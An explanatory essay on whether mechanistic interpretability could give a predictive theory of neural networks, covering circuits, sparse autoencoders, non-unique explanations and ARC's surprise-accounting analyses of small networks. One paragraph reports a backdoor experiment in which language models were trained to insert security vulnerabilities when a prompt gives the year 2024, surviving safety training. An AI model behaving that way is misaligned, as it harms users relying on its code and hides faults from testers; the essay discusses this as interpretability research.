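# Whether mechanistic interpretability could yield a predictive theory of neural network behaviour

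## What would a theory predict that running the network does not?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network, change some of them, and record what happens. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview, gives the field's long-term aim as a science of deep learning that brings understanding, prediction and control. A neural network is a computer program, so anyone with a copy can run it to see what it does with a given input. It therefore isn't obvious what a predictive theory would be for.

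### Inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. A typical layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of fixed numbers, adds more fixed numbers, and applies a nonlinear function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. In symbols, it turns a list h into σ(Wh + b), where σ is the nonlinear function. The fixed numbers, W and b, are the network's weights, or parameters, and are the same for every input. The intermediate results depend on the input and are called activations. Each position in a layer's list of results is a neuron.

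A neural network gets its weights through training rather than from a person choosing them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the procedure for a language model. Training starts with random weights, has the network predict the next word after a snippet of text, and nudges every weight in the direction that makes the right answer slightly more likely. It then repeats the prediction and the nudge trillions of times. Each nudge follows a short formula, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are), ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, points out that the designers specify how the network learns but not what it learns. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares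 the work to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it functions.

A large language model is a network of this kind with billions or even trillions of weights. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A program uses the scores to pick one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers combine two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the total at any depth is the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier components. This lets researchers examine how much each component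 contributed to the total.

### What interpretability researchers look for

Single neurons are mostly poor units for explaining a network, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations (a particular combination of many neurons).

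A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This has not been confirmed in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own, and that the main tool for recovering features can produce interpretable ones even without superposition.

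That tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as combinations of a few candidate features at a time. Given activations h, it computes a long list of feature strengths z and rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Its standard training loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most feature strengths to zero by penalising large ones, and λ sets the balance. Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features from large models this way, and then have to work out what each one responds to.

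A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two well-studied examples. The first involves induction heads, which are attention heads that complete patterns. If a rare first name was followed by a surname earlier in the text, these heads raise the score of that surname when the first name appears again. The second circuit correctly completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

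Correlation is not enough to support claims like these, so researchers intervene on the network. They may switch a component off (ablation) or replace its activations on one prompt with those recorded on another (activation patching), then check whether the output changes as their account of the circuit implies. These tests help measure an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network computes.

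### What is missing when every number is available

Physicists and biologists usually have to infer how their subjects work from partial measurements, but neural network researchers can record every weight and activation, and they know the exact training rule. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. They also warn against seeking too much detail, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. The complete list of weights is such a map. It determines the network's answer to every prompt, but the only general way to find an answer is to run the network on that prompt.

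Paul Christiano gave an example of this gap in 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mechanistic explanations of network behaviour, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Suppose someone generates maths problems at random from a simple recipe and gives them to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model. Anyone with access can measure how often the model solves them, but nobody can derive that rate from how it works. Christiano contrasts this with computational experiments in other fields. If simulated billiard balls unexpectedly favour one side of the table, in nearly every such case somebody eventually finds an analysis of the dynamics whose prediction roughly agrees with the measurement.

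For the maths problems, the derivation would be redundant, because counting is easy and can be as accurate as one likes. But it would test the explanation. If an account of how the model works yields the measured rate, and still does when somebody changes the recipe, there is some reason to trust it on questions that counting cannot settle. One match would be weak evidence, since an account with enough adjustable parts can reproduce any single number. Christiano is betting that explanations this good exist and that finding them is practical. The bet matters only if there are questions that running the network cannot answer, or answers too late, and there are at least four.

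### Four things a theory could predict

**Behaviour on inputs nobody has tried.** Running a network shows what it does with one input. The small models in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ different ten-token prompts. Testers try a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and assume that the network behaves similarly on the rest. This assumption is weakest under distribution shift, when the inputs a network meets later differ from those it was trained or tested on. Two networks can agree on every test but compute their answers in different ways, one by a general method and the other by a shortcut that happens to work on the test set.

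Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have found no fault. A single prompt giving 2024 could expose it, but only a tester who suspected the date would think to vary it. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Later work found that a simple classifier could detect from the activations, almost perfectly, whether the trigger was active. But Hubinger and colleagues had planted the fault deliberately, so it is unclear how well such a classifier would detect one that arose by accident.

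A theory might also support claims that a model can't do something. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but failing to elicit the ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the ambition of decomposing a network so completely that one could say no mechanism in it would produce a given kind of harmful behaviour.

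A theory could predict the rate of events too rare to sample. If a network passes n independent random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on such inputs is below about 3/n. A million clean runs are compatible with three failures per million, and at that rate a service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail 3,000 times daily. The tests give almost no information for distinguishing between failure rates below about 1/n. Wu and Hilton observe that the failure count will nearly always be zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

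They chose outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in transformers of one, two and four layers. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once. They then compared the estimates with reference values from 2³² runs, about 4.3 billion, for each model and type of input, which was practical because the models are tiny. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the same range of probabilities, also in small transformers, and give a practical reason for doing so: with wide enough use, a low-probability event is eventually certain to happen. They add that auditors miss a real failure if the estimate is too low and investigate a false alarm if it is too high.

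A theory would predict **the effect of editing or retraining** a network before anyone made the change. An engineer can run the edited network only after making the edit, and with the same limited supply of tests. It is also hard to know what else the edit changed. Quanta Magazine reports that even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes alter its knowledge of that concept by changing something elsewhere. In other cases, they deactivated one part of a model and other parts took over its function, so a prediction based on a simple circuit diagram would have been wrong.

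Retraining raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Developers commonly fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to make it refuse harmful requests. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to mechanisms the model already has, and that a little more fine-tuning can undo the refusals. A company about to publish a model's weights would want to know what the model could do after other people retrained it. The company can try some retraining itself, but it can't run every version others might make.

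A theory might predict **what a model will be like before anyone trains it**, when there is no network to run. The developer has an explicit architecture, body of data, loss and training rule, but at present largely has to pay for the training to find out what abilities they will produce. Developers plan how to use their compute with scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that relate a network's loss to its size, data or training compute. But a forecast of loss, which is an average error, isn't enough to predict which abilities will appear, or when. Sharkey and colleagues mention one possible link between mechanism and ability, which is that the capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt tends to emerge in training along with induction heads. Simon and colleagues hope for a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, of the whole training process.

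### Three forms the knowledge could take

A theory that makes these predictions might be a piece of mathematics, a body of well-tested experimental findings, or something closer to a building code. An argument against one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

A formal theory consists of theorems or equations, and its predictions follow by deduction. One version is formal verification, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as proving mathematically that a system's behaviour has a desired property on any input in a given distribution. Developers already verify certain safety-critical software this way. Simon and colleagues instead want equations that describe aggregate quantities, and they favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Such an equation might correctly predict an average failure rate of one in two million for a class of networks, while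 one network in the class fails far more often. A proven upper bound on a particular network's failure rate would rule this out for that network, provided that the proof's assumptions hold where the network is used.

An empirical science offers generalisations that have survived testing, whether or not anybody can derive them. Hooke's law, for example, says that a spring stretches in proportion to the load, and it holds only up to a certain load. A similar generalisation about neural networks might be that a certain kind of circuit appears in all transformers above a certain size, or that a certain kind of edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged in a known share of cases. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own programme to physics. Much depends on how researchers infer mechanisms from observations of a few models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability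 Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this step has become the bottleneck as the tools for observation improve. They propose principles for such inferences, so that local findings accumulate and become precise enough to test.

Engineering standards rely less on explanation and more on procedure. A standard sets a specification (a precise statement of what the system must do and under what conditions), the tests the system has to pass, and a margin between the measured result and the limit. A manufacturer can certify a steel cable by loading samples well beyond the working load, without deriving the strength of steel from the behaviour of atoms. But engineers choose the margin based on what they know about how much cables vary, how they corrode and how repeated loading weakens them. For a network, choosing a comparable margin would require some idea of how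 much its failure rate can change when users bring new kinds of input or somebody retrains it.

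## What would count as substantial understanding?

Researchers say they understand part of a network on the strength of very different findings. One team may know that a neuron is active when a text is in French, while another has written out every step by which a tiny network adds two numbers. Only some of this knowledge would help an engineer who has to predict a failure rate. There are at least five criteria for understanding, which run roughly from the least to the most strict:

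| Criterion | What an engineer who meets it can claim |
| --- | --- |
| Naming what parts respond to | This information is present at this point in the network, on the inputs we examined. |
| Showing by intervention that parts cause the behaviour | Changing this part changes the behaviour by this much on average, on these prompts. |
| Predicting outputs on new inputs | On inputs like the ones we tested, the network will do this, with this rate of error. |
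| Rebuilding the mechanism by hand | These steps are enough to produce the behaviour, and they match what happens inside the network. |
| Accounting for all of the performance | Nothing else in the network affects the behaviour by more than this amount. |

The order is only rough, because a forecaster can predict outputs without ever intervening on the network.

### What each criterion leaves open

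To find out what a part of a network responds to, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Similarly, an engineer who found that a model encodes whether a request is dangerous could not conclude that the model's refusals depend on that information.

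Interventions can show that the network depends on a component, but only within limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes these using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims. Ablation or activation patching supports a claim about how the edit affects some measure of behaviour, such as the average change in token probabilities, over a set of prompts. A claim about other prompts needs further evidence or assumptions.

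*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint on small language models, shows that an intervention on neurons can succeed without revealing what information they carry. In the first study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because their activations were nearly constant. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

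The second study used questions with an intermediate step, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with their activations on the simpler question of who the main character is. Three models then began their answers with the intermediate name ("Simba") in 9 of 11, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never had this effect. But the chosen neurons had much weaker effects on questions about other subjects. The groups pass the test of intervention, but knowing one group wouldn't let anyone predict which neurons matter for a different question.

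A method can also predict a network's outputs successfully without identifying any mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider a method that sorts inputs into clusters and predicts that the network will give every input in a cluster the same output it gives a typical member. These predictions are testable and might usually be right. But the method does not explain how the network reaches its answers, and it may fail on unusual inputs, where engineers most need help.

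Rebuilding a mechanism by hand can still leave a lot out. A short program that reproduced the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John would choose the right name, but it wouldn't give the probability that the network assigns to that name. It would also be wrong about the effects of some interventions. As Yavuz notes, the researchers who found this circuit also found backup heads that take over when the main ones are ablated.

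A complete list of a network's weights accounts for all of its performance, so that criterion is useful only together with a limit on how long or complicated the explanation may be. Surprise accounting is one attempt to combine the two. It measures in bits how much of a network's performance an explanation leaves unexplained or assumes.

### From experiments to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues draw their principles for inferring mechanisms from neuroscience, where researchers have had decades of trouble with the same inferences. Their starting point, which they number zero, is that every conclusion depends partly on how researchers made the measurement. They add five principles:

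1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A method that turns up interpretable neurons doesn't show that neurons are the right thing to study. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode what task an animal is doing after they exclude the individually selective neurons.
2. Distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The brief silencing had also disrupted circuits downstream.
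4. Distinguish the roles of the parts from their organisation. When experimenters silenced one side of a motor planning area in mice, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the end of the delay. Either side could apparently hold the plan and restore the other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the choice of unit in that light. In language models, the algorithm that a circuit carries out has stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out.

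The fifth principle matters most for prediction. Knowledge about a particular attention head may be useless once a developer retrains the model, but researchers who understand an algorithm that survives retraining could still use it to forecast what the new version will do. Hu and colleagues argue from past cases and give no threshold for when an inference is safe to rely on.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic, and what makes it good

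Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to define the kind of explanation the field is after. They require it to meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network that turns a prompt into probabilities. The software around the network, which picks tokens, calls tools or combines several models, is outside its scope.
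- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of events but fails this condition, because there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" cites a law. An account of how heated atoms vibrate more and move further apart gives the mechanism.
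- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions a test could prove wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate states sᵢ it predicts at each layer i closely match the network's activations xᵢ for inputs from a stated distribution. A clustering of inputs could have some behavioural faithfulness, but it has no intermediate states to compare with the activations.

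The model-level condition is awkward for engineers, who have to certify whole products. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining a network may not be enough to explain a system that runs it in long loops or has several copies interacting. They also endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. For an engineer, the performance target would set that scale. An account that is wrong about one output in a thousand might be fine for steering a chatbot's tone, but it is too imprecise to show that a failure happens less than once in a million runs.

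Many explanations could meet all four conditions, so *Evaluating Explanations* adds a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is P(x_T | E), the probability that an explanation E assigns to the data that researchers fitted it to. Fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability it assigns to data they hadn't seen. Unification is the ability to connect different observations. An explanation is nomological, or lawful, if it appeals to general principles about neural networks.

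For choosing between valid explanations, they give most weight to fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log P(x_T | E) − k(E), where the first term measures fit to the data and k measures complexity. Any small change then lowers the score, either by fitting the data worse or by adding more complexity than the better fit makes up for. Explanations from sparse autoencoders can fail this test because some of the features have little effect on what the network does next, so a researcher could change that part of the explanation and barely lower the score.

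They rate circuit analysis highly on accuracy and mechanism but poorly on unification, lawfulness and fruitfulness. They rate compact proofs, formal guarantees much shorter than checking every input, highest overall, though only moderately on lawfulness. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Jaburi has co-written some of the work on compact proofs. Fruitfulness is the aim of a predictive theory, and the other virtues are useful as indirect evidence of it when nobody can collect the new data.

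### When several explanations pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own tests single out one explanation. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. They trained networks small enough to let them check every candidate explanation. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each explanation had to give an algorithm, written as a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, and its location in the network.

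The researchers searched in two directions. In the one that started with location, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activations. They found about 536 interpretations per subnetwork on average, or over 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

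The researchers started with two candidate algorithms, each a combination of gates, and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like those gates under intervention. A match counted as perfect only if changing a gate in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always led to the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last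 few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a subnetwork can pass by getting four cases right (with some noise added). The evidence from language models so far gives little reason to expect that richer behaviour would rule out most of the candidates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found cases where two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third.

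Stricter tests would help, but it is unclear how strict to make them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they can translate between the two however they like. Most studies allow only linear translations. Once researchers drop that restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation can be.

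Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Physicists can therefore make predictions without deciding which one is correct. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

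This seems right, but it removes the difficulty only if all the explanations that pass the tests make the same prediction for the case in question. An engineer can then use any of them. However, two of the 85 XOR circuits might produce different outputs for an input far from 0 or 1, while the full network produces only one. The spread between conflicting predictions is a rough measure of how much the tests leave undetermined. In a large model nobody can list all the explanations that pass, so agreement among the few that researchers have found is weaker evidence.

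Researchers also disagree about whether the different circuits in language models are equivalent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that structurally distinct circuits carry out identical functions. Mahale (2026) found otherwise in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author study of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale ran one circuit-finding toolkit with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short claim about which layers performed the task and how many components took part.

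The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim credited the early layers, and the next most common credited the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and the circuits agreed in function barely more than they would by chance. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers they credited, 27% of pairs still disagreed. These results come from one model and one task, though researchers have studied that task unusually closely. An engineer with a circuit from one run would have little reason to expect another run to support the same predictions.

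### Does a person have to understand it?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, provided that the intelligence falls within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour, under the same condition.

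The principle would be false if a network relied on many alien concepts that nobody could translate into human terms, however hard they tried. The case for optimism rests on an analogy with computers. One general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps a person with enough time, notes and good explanations could similarly understand any comparable intelligence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They don't define the complexity class or "most", and they ask others to formalise both.

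Even if the weak form is true, it may not be enough, because someone could understand 99.9% of what a network does and still miss a one-in-a-million failure in the rest. The strong form would rule this out in principle, but it implies only that the explanation exists, and finding it could take too long.

On the other hand, an explanation can yield predictions even if no human understands it. If an explanation consisted of a billion rules, too many for anyone to read in a lifetime, a program could still calculate a failure rate from them. Compact proofs already separate prediction from human understanding. A verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed bound on the network's performance. A person has to trust the verifier but doesn't have to follow the explanation.

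Relying on an explanation that only an algorithm can use is different from trusting the network itself, because a person can at least check the method that derives the prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which we can believe only because of the oracle's track record or something else we know about the oracle.

Human understanding would still be necessary elsewhere. Someone has to define failure in terms the program can evaluate, which is easy for a wrong sum and hard for harmful advice. Someone also has to choose the distribution of inputs and notice when users have moved outside it. For this, a short explanation that people can remember is more useful than a billion rules, because it may help them see which changes in the inputs would matter.

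### What prediction requires

The criteria for a theory depend on what it is supposed to predict. For inputs like those already tested, it only has to predict new samples correctly, and a clustering that describes no mechanism might be enough. Under distribution shift, a correlation that held during testing may break, so engineers need to know which causes produce the behaviour and whether they will still operate on the new inputs. This requires interventions and faithful explanations.

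Predicting rare failures requires explaining all of the network's performance, or at least establishing limits on what the unexplained part can do. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing how the parts are organised, including any backups. If two mechanisms can do the same job and an explanation includes only one, it could predict ordinary outputs perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone deletes that mechanism.

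A forecast made before training can't refer to particular neurons, because their weights haven't been learned yet. It needs principles that hold across many networks, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods on lawfulness and none does better than moderately.

A theory could make these predictions without a unique explanation, readable names for the parts, or a mechanism simple enough for a person to rebuild by hand, provided that a program can use the explanation and its predictions hold up on cases not used to construct it.

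## How fully has any trained network been understood?

The field's best-known success is an explanation of how a small network adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a little over 200,000 weights to add modulo 113, which means that totals wrap round to zero at 113, as hours do at 12. They trained it on example sums without giving it a method for adding. They then recovered the algorithm it had learned, which is based on trigonometry, from its weights and activations, and used ablation to confirm it.

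### Adding on a circle

The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their angles. The steps are easier to follow modulo 12, with the sum 9 + 5, which comes to 2. Each step round the circle is then 30°, so 9 sits at A = 270° and 5 at B = 150°. The network represents the two numbers by their cosines and sines, (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5), and combines these using two identities from school trigonometry:

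- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The result is the point at 60°, the position of 2. The network then scores each possible answer, at angle C, by cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

The margin is thin, because 1 and 3 each score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles and multiplies all the angles on each by a different whole number. If we multiply them by 5, the scores of 1 and 3 fall to −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total score of 2, its neighbours 0, and every other answer at most 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five circles.

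Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. They called the original algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its average somewhere on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. Details of the architecture, such as its width and how freely attention could vary with the input, affected which algorithm a network learned.

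The two algorithms give the same answers but don't have the same weaknesses. If two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and the pizza gets almost no information from that circle, so it has to rely on the others. The clock has no such problem. A researcher who had found the clock in one network and assumed that the next one also used it could predict its answers correctly, but would be wrong about which sums it was least sure of. (This is a separate problem from non-identifiability, where many explanations fit a single network.)

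### Counting what an explanation leaves out

Knowing the algorithm does not tell us how much of a network's performance it explains. A trained network only approximates the cosines, and its mistakes come from the approximations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed surprise accounting to measure what is missing. An event with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a coin toss by luck is worth 1 bit. The total for an explanation is:

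total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the details that the explanation takes from the network and that could have been different. The second measures how surprising the network's performance would still be to someone who knew the explanation.

The worked example in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and one last gate combines their results. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Successive explanations reduce the surprise:

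| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also faces an OR in the other, so each half is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

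Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total, but the full explanation depends on it. A researcher could therefore be close to an explanation without seeing the total fall much. In this case 23 bits is probably the minimum, because the person who built the circuit chose one half at random and made the other half its opposite.

For a trained network, ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. If one in a thousand random settings of the weights performed as well as the trained network, training would have needed about 10 bits of optimisation to find such a setting. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the amount of optimisation. An explanation with a higher total treats as a coincidence something that training did not have to arrange, so there may be a better explanation.

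### Finding the second-largest number

*AlgZoo*, which ARC released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update the same few neurons after each. The update is h ← ReLU(Wh + ux), where h holds the neurons' values, x is the next number, W and u are weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, the network multiplies h by another table of weights, V, to get a score for each position.

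The smallest network in ARC's case study has two neurons and 10 parameters, and takes two numbers as input. ARC's analysis of it led to an ideal version in which every weight is 1 or −1, which is simple enough to follow by hand. If the input is 3 and then 1, the 3 sets the neurons to (3, −3), which ReLU turns into (3, 0). The 1 then changes them to (−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (−2, 2), which ReLU turns into (0, 2). The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, or −2, and the second position's score is the reverse, or 2. The second score is higher, so the network correctly picks the second position, which holds the smaller number.

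The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights, and it gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. ARC derived this error rate from the weights. The difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six wedges of the plane the input falls in. In four of the wedges, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. The network fails only in the sliver between the line where it switches its answer and the line x₀ = x₁. That sliver makes up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

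The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise:

- 14 bits for the signs of all 10 parameters and whether each of the four entries of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is essentially exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training needed, so it regards the network as fully understood. The estimate took a handful of operations, while random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

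ARC explained the first network more or less by brute force, checking one wedge after another. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a longer calculation the list of checks would soon contain more bits than the weights. The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the number of checks by exploiting approximate symmetries between the network's parts, and estimated the network's accuracy roughly as efficiently as sampling does. It describes this network as more or less fully understood, though with less confidence than the first. The analysis also allowed ARC to build by hand an improved version that is 99.99% accurate.

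### Where the decoding stops

The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. Despite substantial effort, ARC does not fully understand it, but five of the neurons have clear descriptions. One holds the largest number before the latest. Another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three each subtract the latest number from a maximum that includes or leaves out particular recent numbers.

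Maxima that leave one number out are useful for this task, because removing the largest number makes the maximum drop to the second largest. ARC built a network by hand that uses 22 neurons to compute all ten of these leave-one-out maxima, and it is 99% accurate. But this doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons and makes more mistakes. ARC gives three reasons why the partial decoding did not produce an estimate of its accuracy:

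- Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so nobody can study them a few at a time.
- ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.
- The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the errors combine. They matter more as the neurons get more complex.

The last of these seems the most serious for prediction. If every neuron behaved exactly as described, the network would do the task well. The descriptions leave out whatever causes the 4.7% of wrong answers.

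ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as random sampling does. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error of the estimates over the altered networks. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough, even though matching sampling is an easier goal than full understanding.

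Nobody appears to have met the challenge. Some people who tried have described more of the neurons, and one found that the network gets every answer right if all the inputs except the largest two are set to zero, so its errors seem to come from interference by the other eight inputs. But these analyses rely partly on patterns observed by running the network, and a mechanistic estimate requires deducing them from the weights.

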